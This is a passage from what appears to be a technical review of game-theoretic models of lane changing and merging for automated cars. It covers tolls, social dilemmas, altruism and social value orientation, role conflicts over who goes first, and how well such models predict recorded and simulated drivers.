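| Lane changes | −26.5% | −6.2% |
| Total travel time | −20.1% | −24.3% |
| Conflicts | −81.5% | −83.4% |
| Tolls minus rewards | $533 | $186 |

With 1,500 vehicles per hour in each lane, conflicts fell by 61.6% under the local scheme and 40.0% under the global one, but travel time hardly changed. Some local tolls reached $1 to $2, several hundred times the social gap in the earlier paper. The two papers use different payoffs and encounters, but a range that wide makes it hard to say what a selfish lane change costs.

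The simulated drivers know the toll for each encounter and respond to it as the game predicts, so the results depend on how well the game describes drivers. Ji and colleagues report that the model correctly predicted 87% of the pairs of actions in the US-101 test data. That figure can't be right, because their table shows that the model correctly predicted only 84% of the through drivers' actions, and a pair is correct only if both actions are. For merging drivers, the model was right 87.7% of the time, as often as a rule that always predicts "stay".

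The paper illustrates the conflict between private and social interest with the following payoffs, the merging driver's first.

| | Through driver doesn't yield | Through driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Merging driver changes lanes** | 2, 2 | 10, 5 |
| **Merging driver stays** | 6, 10 | 6, 6 |

Ji and colleagues mark the 2, 2 outcome as the equilibrium, but it isn't one, because the merging driver could get 6 instead of 2 by staying. The game has two pure equilibria, with total payoffs of 15 and 16. In each, one driver goes and the other gives way. This makes it a coordination problem much like the running example, and a toll can solve it by leaving only one equilibrium. At any toll above 4, staying is dominant for the merging driver, so the through driver goes first. A smaller toll leaves both pure equilibria in place and doesn't make lane changes any rarer in the mixed equilibrium, just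 as larger fines didn't reduce speeding in Tsebelis's example.

### Dilemmas among many drivers

A lane change can also slow drivers outside the two-player game. Ji and colleagues cite an estimate that one discretionary change delays four or five surrounding vehicles, with effects lasting up to 13 seconds. Suppose that merge/yield in the running example lowers the payoff of each of five drivers further back by half a point. The total payoff for everyone then falls from 4 to 1.5, but the two players' payoffs and equilibria don't change. Many such decisions together can form a prisoner's dilemma even if no single pair of drivers is in one.

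Jun Tanimoto's group at Kyushu University looked for such dilemmas with cellular automata, which divide the road into cells and move each car a whole number of cells at every time step. In *Traffic Flow Simulation Dovetailed with Evolutionary Game Theory*, Tanimoto, Kukida and colleagues simulated a two-lane ring road without bottlenecks. Cooperators never change lanes, while defectors change whenever it helps them get ahead. A driver's payoff is their average speed, and the social payoff is the traffic flow. If defectors are always faster than cooperators, selfish drivers will all end up defecting. This is a many-player prisoner's dilemma if traffic flow is highest when everyone cooperates.

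| Density (share of road occupied) | Effect of lane changing |
|---|---|
| 10% | Practically none |
| 14.1% | Good for the driver and for the flow |
| 15.5% | Weak prisoner's dilemma |
| 17.9% | Good for the driver and for the flow |
| 19.4% | Partial dilemma: flow is best if most drivers stay in lane |
| 21.1% | Stronger prisoner's dilemma |
| 24.4% | Mild dilemma: flow is best if a minority stay in lane |
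| 60% | Good for the driver and for the flow |

The dilemmas appear at intermediate densities, where traffic can flow fast but a small disturbance may start a jam. In a dense jam, a driver who moves into a gap uses road space that would otherwise stay empty. The exact boundaries are not very reliable, since the dilemma vanishes at a density of 17.9% and returns at 19.4%. The payoffs also leave out crash risk. *Social dilemma in traffic with heterogeneous drivers* (2020) similarly found a dilemma in overtaking on a single-lane road at intermediate densities if drivers rarely brake at random.

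Lane closures produce a clearer dilemma. *Dilemma game structure hidden in traffic flow at a bottleneck* (Nakata, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2010) simulates two lanes narrowing to one. Cooperators drive in the lane that stays open, while defectors use whichever lane is emptier and cut in just before the closure. In fairly dense traffic, late cut-ins make the jam worse for everyone. Nakata and colleagues suggest that drivers in the open lane should refuse to let defectors in.

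On an open road, refusing to let another driver change lanes can itself reduce traffic flow. In *Complex traffic flow that allows lane-changing and hampering intrinsically contains social-dilemma structures* (Iwamura and Tanimoto, 2017), the driver behind can respond to an attempted lane change by speeding up to block it or slowing down to help. Free-flowing traffic had no social dilemma. At the density where fast traffic is about to break down, several strategies coexisted, as in a many-player game of Chicken, although flow would have been highest if nobody had changed lanes and everybody had blocked. In denser traffic, selfish drivers did stay in their lanes and block, but this gave the lowest flow because it prevented the lane changes that would have evened out traffic between the two lanes.

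So neither changing lanes nor blocking is always the antisocial choice. An automated car that always let others in, or always kept them out, would help traffic at some densities and hurt it at others.

### Dilemmas in recorded lane changes

Chung and colleagues looked for social dilemmas in the payoffs they had fitted to 7,636 recorded lane changes. They count a driver as being in a social dilemma if the driver prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, to cooperating alone, and to an even chance of exploiting or being exploited, but still has a reason to defect. That reason can be greed, when exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with one, or fear, when defecting against a defector gives a higher payoff than cooperating with one. The prisoner's dilemma involves both, chicken only greed, and the stag hunt only fear, so players in a stag hunt would cooperate if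 they trusted each other.

About 4% of lane changers and 11% of through drivers were in a dilemma, mostly a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Both drivers were in a dilemma in only 33 encounters, and only one of those was a prisoner's dilemma for both.

Drivers may lose by acting separately more often than these low figures suggest. The running example doesn't meet the definition of a dilemma, because yielding alone is worth 1 and mutual caution is worth only 0. Encounters like it would not count as dilemmas, even though drivers can lose almost 90% of their joint payoff in them.

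The fitted payoffs have the same statistical problem as Kang and Rakha's. Recorded choices don't show whether a driver prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, because the other driver's action differs between the two. The penalty on large coefficients doesn't resolve this, since many different sets of payoffs incur the same penalty. The 4% and 11% therefore depend partly on where the fitting procedure happened to stop.

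Chung and colleagues then simulated 400 vehicles that tend to copy neighbours with higher payoffs. Cooperation increased over time whatever the share of automated cars, but this result relies on the same uncertain comparisons.

### Giving weight to the other driver's payoff

The simplest way to model a considerate driver is to replace the driver's own payoff r with

r* = (1 − α)r + α · r(other).

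At α = 0 the driver is selfish, at α = 1/2 both payoffs count equally, and at α = 1 only the other driver's payoff counts. Aggressiveness, when modeled as a weight on progress, instead changes how a driver values their own time and risk.

Such concern can remove a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, if a suspect's partner stays silent, the suspect gets 3 for staying silent and 4 − 3α for giving evidence. If the partner gives evidence, the suspect gets 1 + 3α for staying silent and 2 for giving evidence. When α is above 1/3, staying silent is better in both cases, so both suspects stay silent.

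In the running example, going first is worth 3 − 2α and going second is worth 1 + 2α. The payoffs when both drivers go or both yield stay at −10 and 0, because they are the same for both drivers. If the other driver yields, going is better than yielding, since 3 − 2α is at least 1 and yielding gives 0. If the other driver goes, yielding is better, since 1 + 2α is far above −10. Both pure equilibria therefore remain at every α from 0 to 1.

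The value of α changes which equilibrium a driver prefers. Below α = 1/2, drivers would rather go first, and above it they would rather let the other go first. Two very considerate drivers are then like two people at a door who each say "after you". Their concern helps little in the mixed equilibrium. The last column gives the total in the original points.

| α of both drivers | Each goes | Both go | Both hesitate | Joint payoff |
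|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 4.6% | 62% | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 2.0% | 73% | 0.57 |
| 1 | 7% | 0.5% | 86% | 0.43 |

Drivers who care about each other as much as themselves recover only 0.14 of the missing 3.57 points. Completely selfless drivers recover none of them, because their extra hesitation cancels out the benefit of fewer conflicts.

Concern for the other driver helps more if the drivers differ in how much they care and know it. Suppose the merging driver is selfish and the through driver has α = 0.8. Both then prefer merge/yield to wait/keep speed, the merging driver by 3 to 1 and the through driver by 2.6 to 1.4, so both have a good reason to expect merge/yield. But wait/keep speed is still an equilibrium, and strangers can't see each other's α.

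### Social value orientation

Psychologists describe the same kind of preference with an angle called social value orientation (SVO). Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, define a driver's utility as

g = cos(φ) · own reward + sin(φ) · other driver's reward.

A driver with φ = 0° is egoistic, a driver with 45° is prosocial and a driver with 90° is altruistic. Between 0° and 90°, the angle corresponds to α = sin φ ÷ (sin φ + cos φ), so a prosocial driver has α = 1/2. The paper cites studies that classify about 50% of people as prosocial and about 40% as individualistic.

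The angle can be negative, unlike α, which lies between 0 and 1. A competitive driver, at −45°, cares only about doing better than the other driver. In the running example, both drivers lose 10 points in a contested merge, so this driver regards it as a draw and prefers it to giving way. Going becomes the dominant strategy below about −40°. Two drivers at −42° are in a prisoner's dilemma, which could not occur with the original payoffs.

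Schwarting and colleagues use SVO to predict other drivers and plan an automated car's movements:

1. Learn a reward function from NGSIM recordings by inverse reinforcement learning.
2. For a range of candidate angles, predict the path the other driver would take.
3. Compare each prediction with the observed path. The closer the match, the more likely the angle.
4. Choose an angle for the automated car and compute a Nash equilibrium in which every driver maximises their own g.
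5. Carry out the first part of the car's plan, then update the estimates and repeat.

To compute the equilibrium quickly, they combine the conditions for each driver's best response into one optimisation problem. Solving it gives a local solution, so another equilibrium may exist. They also describe an alternative to step 3 that scores an angle by how close the observed path is to optimal for a driver with that angle.

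The cut-in example from the leader-follower games shows how a driver's motion can reveal their angle. If h is the sharpness of the cut-in, a selfish human brakes by half of h. A prosocial human, who also counts the danger to the other car, brakes by two thirds of h. But so does a selfish human who gives danger twice the weight. An estimate of the angle therefore separates kindness from caution only if the reward function already reflects how cautious that driver is.

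### Ninety-two merges and a simulated left turn

Schwarting and colleagues tested their predictions on 92 recorded merges into congested traffic. The baseline model treats other cars as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes.

| Prediction model | Mean squared position error (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|
| No interaction | 1.000 |
| Game with egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best constant SVO for each encounter | 0.821 |
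| Game with SVO updated during the encounter | 0.753 |

The paper's main result is the 25% reduction in error from the first row to the last. The game alone accounts for 5 percentage points of this, and adding SVO reduces the remaining error by about 20%. Because these are squared errors, the typical error in metres falls by only about 13% from the baseline.

The best version also lets SVO change within seconds. In the paper's main example, the through driver seems egoistic at 2 seconds and leaves too small a gap, then drops back at 5 seconds and seems more prosocial. Once the other car has merged, the driver closes the gap and seems egoistic again. The driver's character probably didn't change twice in one merge, so the SVO angle may be continually correcting for errors in the reward function. Comparing this version with a model that updates another quantity just as often, such as the preferred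 following distance, would show whether the predictions improve because of social preferences.

The same doubt applies to the finding that merging drivers are more competitive than the others (p < 0.002). A driver who is running out of ramp has a selfish reason to push in, and will look competitive if the reward function gives too little weight to that urgency.

In a simulated merge, the method recovered another driver's true angle of 80° once the cars began to interact near the end of the lane. The estimate was unreliable before and after the interaction, because a driver's concern for someone shows only when their actions affect that person. The simulated driver followed the model being fitted, so this tests the estimation procedure but not whether the model describes real drivers.

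In the left-turn simulation, an automated car waits to cross a stream of oncoming traffic. It correctly predicts that the first two drivers, who are egoistic, will keep going. The third driver, who is altruistic, slows down and widens the gap ahead, and the automated car turns through it. A planner that recognises such a driver doesn't have to wait for the road to clear, which might never happen in heavy traffic. The simulation is a single staged example and doesn't measure how often the planner succeeds or makes errors.

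In the running example, a purely selfish through driver brakes if the turning car has clearly committed to going, as would drivers at every angle from −40° to 90°. Schwarting and colleagues, by contrast, motivate the method by arguing that a purely selfish through driver would never brake for a turning car. A through driver who slows down may therefore be kind, or may simply expect the other car to turn. An automated car that mistakes this expectation for kindness could rely on courtesy that isn't there and start a turn when it should have waited.

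## When the drivers disagree about who goes first

If both drivers in the running example believe that they lead, both go and each gets −10. If both believe that they follow, both hold back and each gets 0. In both cases, each driver correctly solves the game they think they are in, but the two games have different leaders.

Modellers usually prevent such disagreements with a rule about who leads. The rule works only if both drivers apply it and reach the same answer.

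| The leader is | The rule fails when |
|---|---|
| The driver who is changing lanes | The through driver doesn't intend to make room |
| The driver in front | The cars are level |
| The driver nearer the conflict point | The other car is faster and will arrive first |
| The driver who will arrive first | The arrival times are nearly equal |
| The driver with legal priority | One driver ignores the law, or the law is unclear |
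| The automated car | The human also expects to lead, or both cars are automated |

Even a sensible rule, such as letting the first car to arrive go first, tends to fail when the cars would arrive at nearly the same time, which is when they most need it. Suppose two cars will arrive 0.2 seconds apart, and each estimates the difference with an independent error whose standard deviation is 0.3 seconds. Each car gets the order wrong about 25% of the time, so they disagree in 38% of encounters. In half of those, both believe they are first. If the true difference is one second, they disagree in fewer than one encounter in a thousand, but the conflict is also much milder.

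The last rule in the table is common. Zhang, Han and Grammatico (2023), in *An Efficient Game-Theoretic Planner for Automated Lane Merging with Multi-Modal Behavior Understanding*, note that most leader-follower planners for merging make the automated car the leader, and that the reason isn't always clear. This choice is convenient for the designer of a single car, but two cars with the same software would both act as leader.

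### What a disagreement costs

Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020), in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, measured how much disagreement about who goes first worsens a simulated lane change. They call it "conflict" when players end up at different pure equilibria because they have not agreed on their roles. "Role conflict" is a clearer name, since the drivers are in a driving conflict whether they agree or not.

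In Geary and colleagues' scenario, one car has to leave its lane because a fire engine is parked ahead, and a second car is in the next lane. The first car can merge ahead of the second or behind it, and the second can continue or yield. Each car plans 4 seconds ahead, follows the plan for 0.4 seconds, then plans again. The plan includes a path for the other car, which assumes that the other car agrees about who goes first. Geary and colleagues varied the starting positions by up to one and a half car lengths and recorded how long both cars took to reach their goals. They stopped each run at 10 seconds and also scored failed runs, such as crashes, as 10 seconds.

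| Assumed roles | Car changing lanes | Other car | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree that the lane changer leads | Merges ahead | Yields | 6.25 s |
| Both agree that the other car leads | Merges behind | Continues | 4.87 s |
| Both think they lead | Merges ahead | Continues | 9.89 s |
| Both think they follow | Merges behind | Yields | 10.0 s |

The last two averages mostly reflect how many runs failed. An average of 10.0 seconds means every run failed. If successful runs took about 6 seconds, an average of 9.89 means only about 3% of the runs with two leaders succeeded. Even when the drivers agreed on who would go first, the lane changer sometimes crashed when it tried to merge ahead of a car that had started in front of it.

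The scoring counts both a crash and a standstill as 10 seconds, so it doesn't reflect how much worse a crash is. In the running example, a crash is worth −10 and a standstill is worth 0.

The cars crashed even though every plan had to keep them apart, because each car relied on the other to carry out its half of the plan. Replanning every 0.4 seconds corrected the positions but not the mistaken assumption about the roles. The simulation therefore shows what happens when neither driver learns from the other's behaviour. Most human drivers would notice within a second or two that the other car wasn't giving way, although that may be too late.

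### The Area of Conflict

Roles stop mattering if both drivers prefer the same order. Geary and colleagues therefore asked how often this happens when drivers give some weight α to the other's payoff, as in the altruism model of the previous section. Their measure, the Area of Conflict, is the share of all pairs (α₁, α₂), with both weights between 0 and 1, for which the drivers prefer different equilibria. If every weight is equally common, it is also the probability that two random drivers could come into role conflict.

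Let A be what the merging driver gains by going first instead of second, and B the same for the through driver. When the merging driver goes first, that driver gains A and the through driver loses B. The merging driver therefore prefers to go first if

(1 − α₁)A > α₁B, or α₁ < A/(A + B).

By the same argument, the through driver prefers to go first if α₂ < B/(A + B). The drivers are in conflict if both inequalities hold, so that both want to go first, or if neither does, so that both want to go second. Each of these regions is a rectangle with area AB/(A + B)², which makes the Area of Conflict

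2AB/(A + B)².

The area is 0.5 when the stakes are equal (A = B), as in the running example, where both drivers gain 2 by going first. If the merging driver has three times as much at stake, the area falls to 0.375, because more pairs of drivers agree that the merging driver should go first.

The measure depends heavily on how altruism varies among drivers. If stakes are equal and nobody cares more about a stranger than about themselves, every α is below 1/2, and both drivers in every pair want to go first.

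Geary and colleagues propose a variant called augmented altruism, in which drivers care about the other's satisfaction, which in turn includes the other's concern for them. The two altered payoffs then depend on each other:

r₁* = (1 − α₁)r₁ + α₁r₂* and r₂* = (1 − α₂)r₂ + α₂r₁*.

Solving the pair gives

r₁* = [(1 − α₁)r₁ + α₁(1 − α₂)r₂] ÷ (1 − α₁α₂).

The merging driver now prefers to go first if (1 − α₁)A > α₁(1 − α₂)B. With equal stakes, the Area of Conflict is 2 ln 2 − 1, or about 0.386. Geary and colleagues find that augmented altruism has the smallest area of the models they compare as long as neither driver's stake is more than about three times the other's.

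In *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards*, Geary and Gouk (2020) checked these areas in an earlier simulation with five levels of altruism for each car. Of the 25 combinations, 13 (52%) led to conflict under ordinary altruism and 9 (36%) under the augmented version, close to the theoretical values.

However, the smaller area is not necessarily safer. Under augmented altruism, the two drivers can never both prefer to go second, because that would require α₁α₂ > 1. The whole area of 0.386 therefore consists of encounters in which both want to go first.

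| Model, equal stakes | Both want to go first | Both want to go second | Area of Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish drivers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Altruism | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Augmented altruism | 0.386 | 0 | 0.386 |

Under ordinary altruism, two very considerate drivers with α = 0.8 each put a weight of 0.8 on the other's payoff, so both want to yield. Under augmented altruism, each also knows that the other would enjoy letting them through. The weights become 0.56 on their own payoff and 0.44 on the other's, so both want to go.

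The change removes the polite standstills and makes the dangerous encounters more common. If every driver in the running example insisted on the order they preferred, the average payoff per driver would be −1.5 under ordinary altruism and −2.6 under augmented altruism. The Area of Conflict does not reflect this difference because it counts a standstill and a collision equally.

### Eleven people and a keyboard

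Geary and colleagues then tested whether people drive as these models assume. Eleven participants used the arrow keys to steer a simulated car beside an automated one, at about 5 m/s on a 100-metre stretch of road. They produced more than 1,400 trajectories. In some runs the participant had to change lanes, and in others the automated car did.

Before each run, participants were told to drive either "as if in a rush" or "considerately". The automated car was either aggressive or passive, and the participants weren't told which. Considerate participants consistently let the automated car go first. Participants in a rush got ahead of the passive car but crashed into the aggressive one. A considerate participant and a passive car never reached a standstill, because the automated car changed its behaviour only when the participant was ahead of it.

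Geary and colleagues conclude that models with altruism describe people better than a leader-follower game between selfish drivers, but the evidence for this is thin. When participants who had been told to drive considerately let the other car go first, they were following an instruction. This shows that they understood what considerate driving looks like, but not how much weight they would give a stranger's payoff on an ordinary trip. Participants also faced no consequences for crashing, which probably made the rushed drivers bolder.

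In the second experiment, on augmented altruism, the same participants changed lanes four more times. Geary and colleagues told them that the automated car had learned from their earlier driving and would now be more aggressive, less aggressive, more passive or less passive than they had been, but it was the same passive car every time. Participants who expected a more aggressive or less passive car merged behind it, and those who expected the opposite merged ahead.

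According to Geary and colleagues, this supports augmented altruism, because the participants' choices depended on the other driver's altruism as well as their own. But a completely selfish driver would also respond to the other driver's altruism. In the running example, a selfish merging driver merges if the probability that the through driver keeps speed is below 3/14. Hearing that the other car is aggressive raises that probability, and hearing that it is passive lowers it. The participants may only have been predicting what the other car would do.

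Augmented altruism doesn't predict the result for most plausible drivers. With equal stakes, a leader whose α is below 1/2 prefers to go first whatever the other driver's α is. So if participants saw themselves as leaders, the model explains their change of mind only if they cared more about the automated car than about themselves. If they saw themselves as followers, ordinary altruism predicts the change too, since a follower has to anticipate the leader's choice. A better test would be to tell participants that the other car is certain to yield, and vary only how much its driver is said to care about them.

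### Tests on one-tenth-scale cars

A 2026 study from Virginia Tech, *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, tested role conflict on a physical track. Two one-tenth-scale cars approached a crossing at right angles. Each car's controller compared a short list of accelerations a hundred times a second by their effect over the next 1.5 seconds, penalizing deviation from the desired speed, hard acceleration and closeness to the other car.

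 The researchers tested a Nash version and a leader-follower version of the controller.

| Test | Simulation | Scale cars |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, equal start | Both stop and stay stopped | Both stop and stay stopped |
| Nash, unequal start | One passes, then the other | One passes, then the other |
| Agreed leader and follower, equal start | Leader goes, follower yields | Leader goes, follower yields |
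| Two leaders | Reported as one car yielding | Collision |
| Two followers | No test reported | Both stop |

A Nash controller doesn't assign roles that the cars could confuse, but the equal start still left the right of way unresolved. The controller picks the equilibrium that minimises the sum of both cars' speed and acceleration costs and their shared collision cost, which is counted once. When the cars are in identical positions, this sum is the same whichever car goes first. The published algorithm keeps the first minimum it finds as it works through a list of the car's own accelerations. If that list begins with the hardest braking, each car will select the equilibrium in which it yields, which could explain the standstill. A small difference in starting speed or position broke the tie.

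The researchers attribute the different results for two leaders to noisy measurements of position and speed on the real cars, and warn that safety in simulation may not carry over to hardware. The warning is sound, but their own figures cast doubt on this example. In the simulated run, the centres of the two cars came within 2.3 centimetres of each other. A one-tenth-scale car is roughly 40 centimetres long, so the simulated cars must have overlapped, and the simulation probably contained the same collision as the track.

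The leader still yielded when the other car held a constant speed and ignored the game, because the predicted collision penalty outweighed the benefit of going. When the other car approached fast and then braked, the leader crossed, while cars using the Nash and follower controllers stayed where they were. The Virginia Tech paper doesn't report how many times the hardware tests were repeated, so the tests show that two leaders can crash but not how often.

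The tests continue a line of simulation studies. *Nash or Stackelberg?* (2024), by Bateman, Xin and colleagues, compared Nash and Stackelberg controllers at intersections. According to the Virginia Tech paper's summary, Nash games that included all the vehicles at once may handle drivers who break traffic rules better than games between pairs of vehicles, but they took longer to compute. That result compares games with different numbers of players, so it doesn't show whether a Nash or a Stackelberg game is safer between two cars. A master's thesis, *Nash, Stackelberg and hybrid games*, also compares the two games on safety, travel efficiency and computing time, and develops a hybrid of them.

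### Letting the situation choose the leader

In the 2023 merging planner by Zhang and colleagues, the automated car chooses a gap and a sideways position, and the cars in the target lane either assert themselves or yield. The planner simulates every combination, records the costs in a table and looks for pure Nash equilibria. If it finds several, it picks the one with the lowest total cost. If it finds none, it treats the automated car as the follower.

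For each of several initial beliefs about the other drivers, the planner was run from 500 random starting situations. It always found a Nash equilibrium, and the one it picked was always also a Stackelberg equilibrium with one side or the other as leader. In effect, the total cost determines which side leads in each situation.

Zhang and colleagues then ran 200 simulated merges at each of two traffic speeds to compare the Nash planner with one that always made the automated car the leader. At about 5 m/s, the car collided in 1% of runs under the Nash planner and 6% under the other planner. At about 10 m/s, it collided in 5% and 11% of runs, respectively. Merging under the Nash planner took 0.6 seconds longer at the lower speed and almost the same time at the higher speed.

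These differences are too large to be due to chance, and they show roughly how much performance suffers when the automated car is assumed always to lead. The effect depends on the traffic, though, and most of the simulated drivers in the target lane were selfish, which is the worst case for a car designed to expect others to make room.

The lowest-total rule doesn't resolve the running example, because both equilibria have a total payoff of 4. Even when the totals are only nearly equal, two cars with slightly different estimates of the costs may pick different equilibria, which brings back the role conflict.

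### Reading the other driver's role

A driver can also start without a fixed role and infer the other driver's role from how the other car moves. Suppose a merging driver thinks the through driver is equally likely to be a leader or a follower. Half a second from now, a leader would be travelling at 4.5 m/s and a follower at 3.5 m/s, both with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. If the through driver is then travelling at 3.8 m/s, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a follower to 69%. A second observation that favours a follower equally strongly raises it to 83%.

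In the running example, merging is worthwhile if the probability that the through driver will keep speed is below 21%. That probability is 31% after the first observation, so the merging driver should still wait. It falls to 17% after the second, so the merging driver should go.

Watching who acts first is less informative. In the recorded merges that Li, Nie and colleagues timed, the two drivers changed speed within 0.4 seconds of each other in 44% to 59% of cases, and one clearly changed speed first in 34% to 48%. The leader therefore cannot be identified from timing in about half of these merges. The direction of the change may still help, since a driver who brakes while the other accelerates has probably accepted going second.

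*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) adds the possibility that the other driver's role changes. The simulated human driver estimates the automated car's role from the car's motion and tends to adopt the opposite one. The automated car can exploit this by driving like a leader until the human becomes a follower.

They tested the idea at a crossing, with both cars starting about 20 metres away at around 4 m/s, in 1,000 runs for each setting. When the human started as leader and both cars used the ordinary leader-follower model, the human always went first. When the automated car used the persuasive planner instead, it went first in 87.8% of runs. It still went first in 78.1% of runs when the human had only a 30% chance of switching roles at each opportunity and the planner's model wrongly set that chance at 100%. No run ended in a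 collision.

The planner was very sensitive to error in the other direction, when it underestimated the probability that the human would switch. If the human always switched but the planner put the probability at 98%, the automated car went first in 78.9% of runs in which the human started as leader. At 95%, it never did. He and colleagues trace this difference to a safety limit that allows only plans with a predicted collision risk of at most 2%. The car therefore tries to persuade the human only when the estimated probability of success is close to 100%. The limit protects people only if that estimate is right. A planner that assumes 100% when the true probability is 30% can still meet the limit in its calculations.

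The human in these tests was a copy of the planner's own model of the human, except for the probability of switching. Two adaptive drivers could also keep disagreeing. If both start as leaders, notice the disagreement and switch at the same moment, they become two followers, and then perhaps two leaders again. If each switches with probability 1/2, exactly one switches half the time, and the disagreement lasts two rounds on average. He and colleagues didn't test this case, because their runs with two adaptive drivers always began with one leader and one follower.

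### Announcing the order

Role conflict disappears if someone with authority announces who goes first. *Who Plays First?* (Hu, Dragotto and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that a central regulator, such as an air traffic controller, can use to find the order of moves with the lowest total cost. The regulator broadcasts this order, and each vehicle then plans around those ahead of it and sends its plan to those behind. The search is hard with many vehicles, because even eight aircraft can move in 40,320 different orders.

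Two cars can go in only two orders, and in the running example both orders have the same total payoff, so a coin toss would choose between them as well as an optimisation. The benefit comes entirely from announcing the order. But both cars must receive the announcement and obey it, which rules out most encounters with human drivers unless there is a traffic light.

Without a regulator, drivers can signal to each other. In the running example, a driver who believes the other will go does best to let them, so a signal helps unless both drivers signal at once that they are going. Motion is slower than a radio message but often more convincing, since a car that has braked hard can no longer reach the conflict point first. The persuasive planner relies on this kind of signal. The 2023 merging planner uses a gentler version, in which the car moves to a line between the two lanes and updates its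 driver-model estimates from the other driver's reaction.

### A plan for each answer

The remaining option is to postpone the choice. Zhang, Han and Grammatico (2025), in *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control*, extended their 2023 planner so that it prepares a separate continuation for each equilibrium the other driver might be playing. The planned path is a tree whose branches share the first step, which has to be safe whichever equilibrium is correct. After that, one branch might complete the merge in front of a driver who yields, while another returns to the original lane.

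In the running example, if the through driver is equally likely to yield or keep speed, merging at once is worth −3.5 on average and waiting is worth 0.5. A merging driver who could find out what the through driver will do before choosing would get 3 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 2. Keeping both options open is therefore better as long as the delay lowers that average by less than 1.5.

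Zhang and colleagues tested the branching planner in 100 merging situations taken from recorded traffic. In one set of simulations, the other cars repeated their recorded movements and couldn't react. The branching planner and its 2023 predecessor had no collisions, but the other planners did, including one that used a Stackelberg equilibrium and one that assumed others would always yield. When the other cars could react, collisions fell sharply, and the planners that assumed cooperation did well.

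The 2023 planner also avoided every collision, so branching mainly added a margin of safety. In most situations, the branching planner kept a longer time to collision and steered more smoothly. It also moved the car slightly less far towards the target lane. In one example, a driver in the target lane slowed down for a second and then sped up again. Both planners started to change lanes and then turned back, but the branching planner left more room.

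The tree optimistically assumes that the automated car will know the other driver's choice for certain after the first step. Replanning ten times a second limits the damage when the choice takes longer to become clear, but it may never become clear if the other car is waiting too. Two cars with branching planners that meet on equal terms could each keep their options open until the other commits. The tests did not cover this case, since they had only one such car at a time.

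## How well the models predict real drivers

An automated car that relies on another driver's response needs a model that predicts what people do. Papers on driving games use four kinds of test, which vary a lot in difficulty:

- **Fitting past choices.** Researchers adjust the payoffs until the model reproduces encounters they already have. With enough parameters, a model can pass this test even if it is wrong about why drivers act.
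- **Predicting held-out choices.** The model predicts encounters that played no part in the fitting. Kang and Rakha's 88% for merges and Lian and colleagues' 79% for left turns are results of this kind, and Arbis and Dixit's comparison of totals is a weaker version.
- **Reproducing whole trajectories.** The model has to generate each car's position at every moment, so errors accumulate and cars can crash.
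- **Beating a model without strategic reasoning.** A similar model whose drivers don't anticipate each other predicts the same data. The difference in accuracy is what the game contributes.

### Merging games as simulated traffic

In *Performance comparison of lane-changing models for merging scenarios in traffic simulation*, Solernou, Paschalidis and colleagues (2021) tested three game-theoretic merging models for controlling background traffic in a driving simulator at the University of Leeds: a 2007 model by Liu, Xin and colleagues, a 2018 model by Yu, Tseng and Langari, and a 2020 model with memory by Kang and Rakha. The baseline was Gipps's 1986 rule, in which the merging driver looks for a safe gap and gets no help from drivers in the main lane.

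The models were compared on traffic flow, safety and similarity to NGSIM recordings from Interstate 80. The first test road was a three-lane motorway with an acceleration lane only 40 metres long. The table gives averages over 20 one-hour simulations in the heaviest traffic.

| Model | Vehicles per hour | Merges per hour | Lane-change crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps rule | 7,276 | 1,737 | 0 |
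| Liu and colleagues | 10,029 | 2,509 | 736 |
| Yu and colleagues | 10,147 | 2,540 | 715 |
| Kang and Rakha | 8,657 | 2,179 | 226 |

The first two games produced more than one crash for every four merges, and Kang and Rakha's game produced about one for every ten. In the lightest traffic, Kang and Rakha's rate fell to about one in a hundred. The Gipps rule avoids collisions by design, so its lack of crashes isn't evidence that it is realistic. The games' higher traffic flow isn't an advantage, because hundreds of real crashes an hour would have blocked the road.

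Solernou and colleagues attribute the crashes to the games' design. In Liu's game, drivers decide only once, so they can't correct a bad decision. In Yu's game, drivers reconsider every 0.3 seconds, but their payoffs don't include the end of the acceleration lane, so they can put off merging until only a dangerous merge is left. Kang and Rakha's game has neither weakness.

Some of the crashes may come from details the Leeds researchers had to add, because the game covers the decision to merge but not how the car then moves. Their simulated drivers accepted gaps of 0.4 seconds behind and 0.5 seconds ahead. Drivers who still intended to merge when they reached the end of the lane did so even if it was dangerous.

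On the simulated Interstate 80, the four models produced similar traffic flow. The real recordings contain no crashes. Kang and Rakha's game produced almost none, perhaps partly because they had fitted it to NGSIM data, though from another motorway. The other two games each averaged more than 80 crashes in the first 15-minute period, counting rear-end crashes.

No model was closest to the recordings on every measure. All four passed a standard check on traffic volume, but the researchers had already set the number of vehicles and their target speeds to match the data. The two games that produced the most crashes correlated most strongly with recorded merging conflicts, at 0.58 and 0.56, compared with 0.30 for the Gipps rule and 0.27 for Kang and Rakha's game. That ranking is weak evidence because it rests on only three recorded periods, and the researchers repeated each period's values to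 match 20 simulations.

The models failed more clearly at predicting where drivers merge. Most real drivers used nearly the whole acceleration lane and merged smoothly, while the simulated drivers tried to merge as soon as they were allowed to. All four models had this problem, whether or not they included a game.

### Two people and one merge point

Traffic recordings don't show how drivers use their pedals, and researchers can't choose the cars' starting positions. Siebinga and colleagues solved both problems with a coupled simulator. Nine pairs of volunteers, with an average age of 25, drove towards a merge point while watching both cars from above on a screen. They could accelerate and brake but not steer. A curtain and headphones kept them from communicating except through their cars' movements.

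The cars left a tunnel at about 10 m/s and would collide if neither driver changed speed. The researchers told participants to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision. After a collision, both participants had to wait 20 seconds. Each pair drove 11 combinations of starting speeds and positions ten times, and only 28 of the 990 trials ended in a collision.

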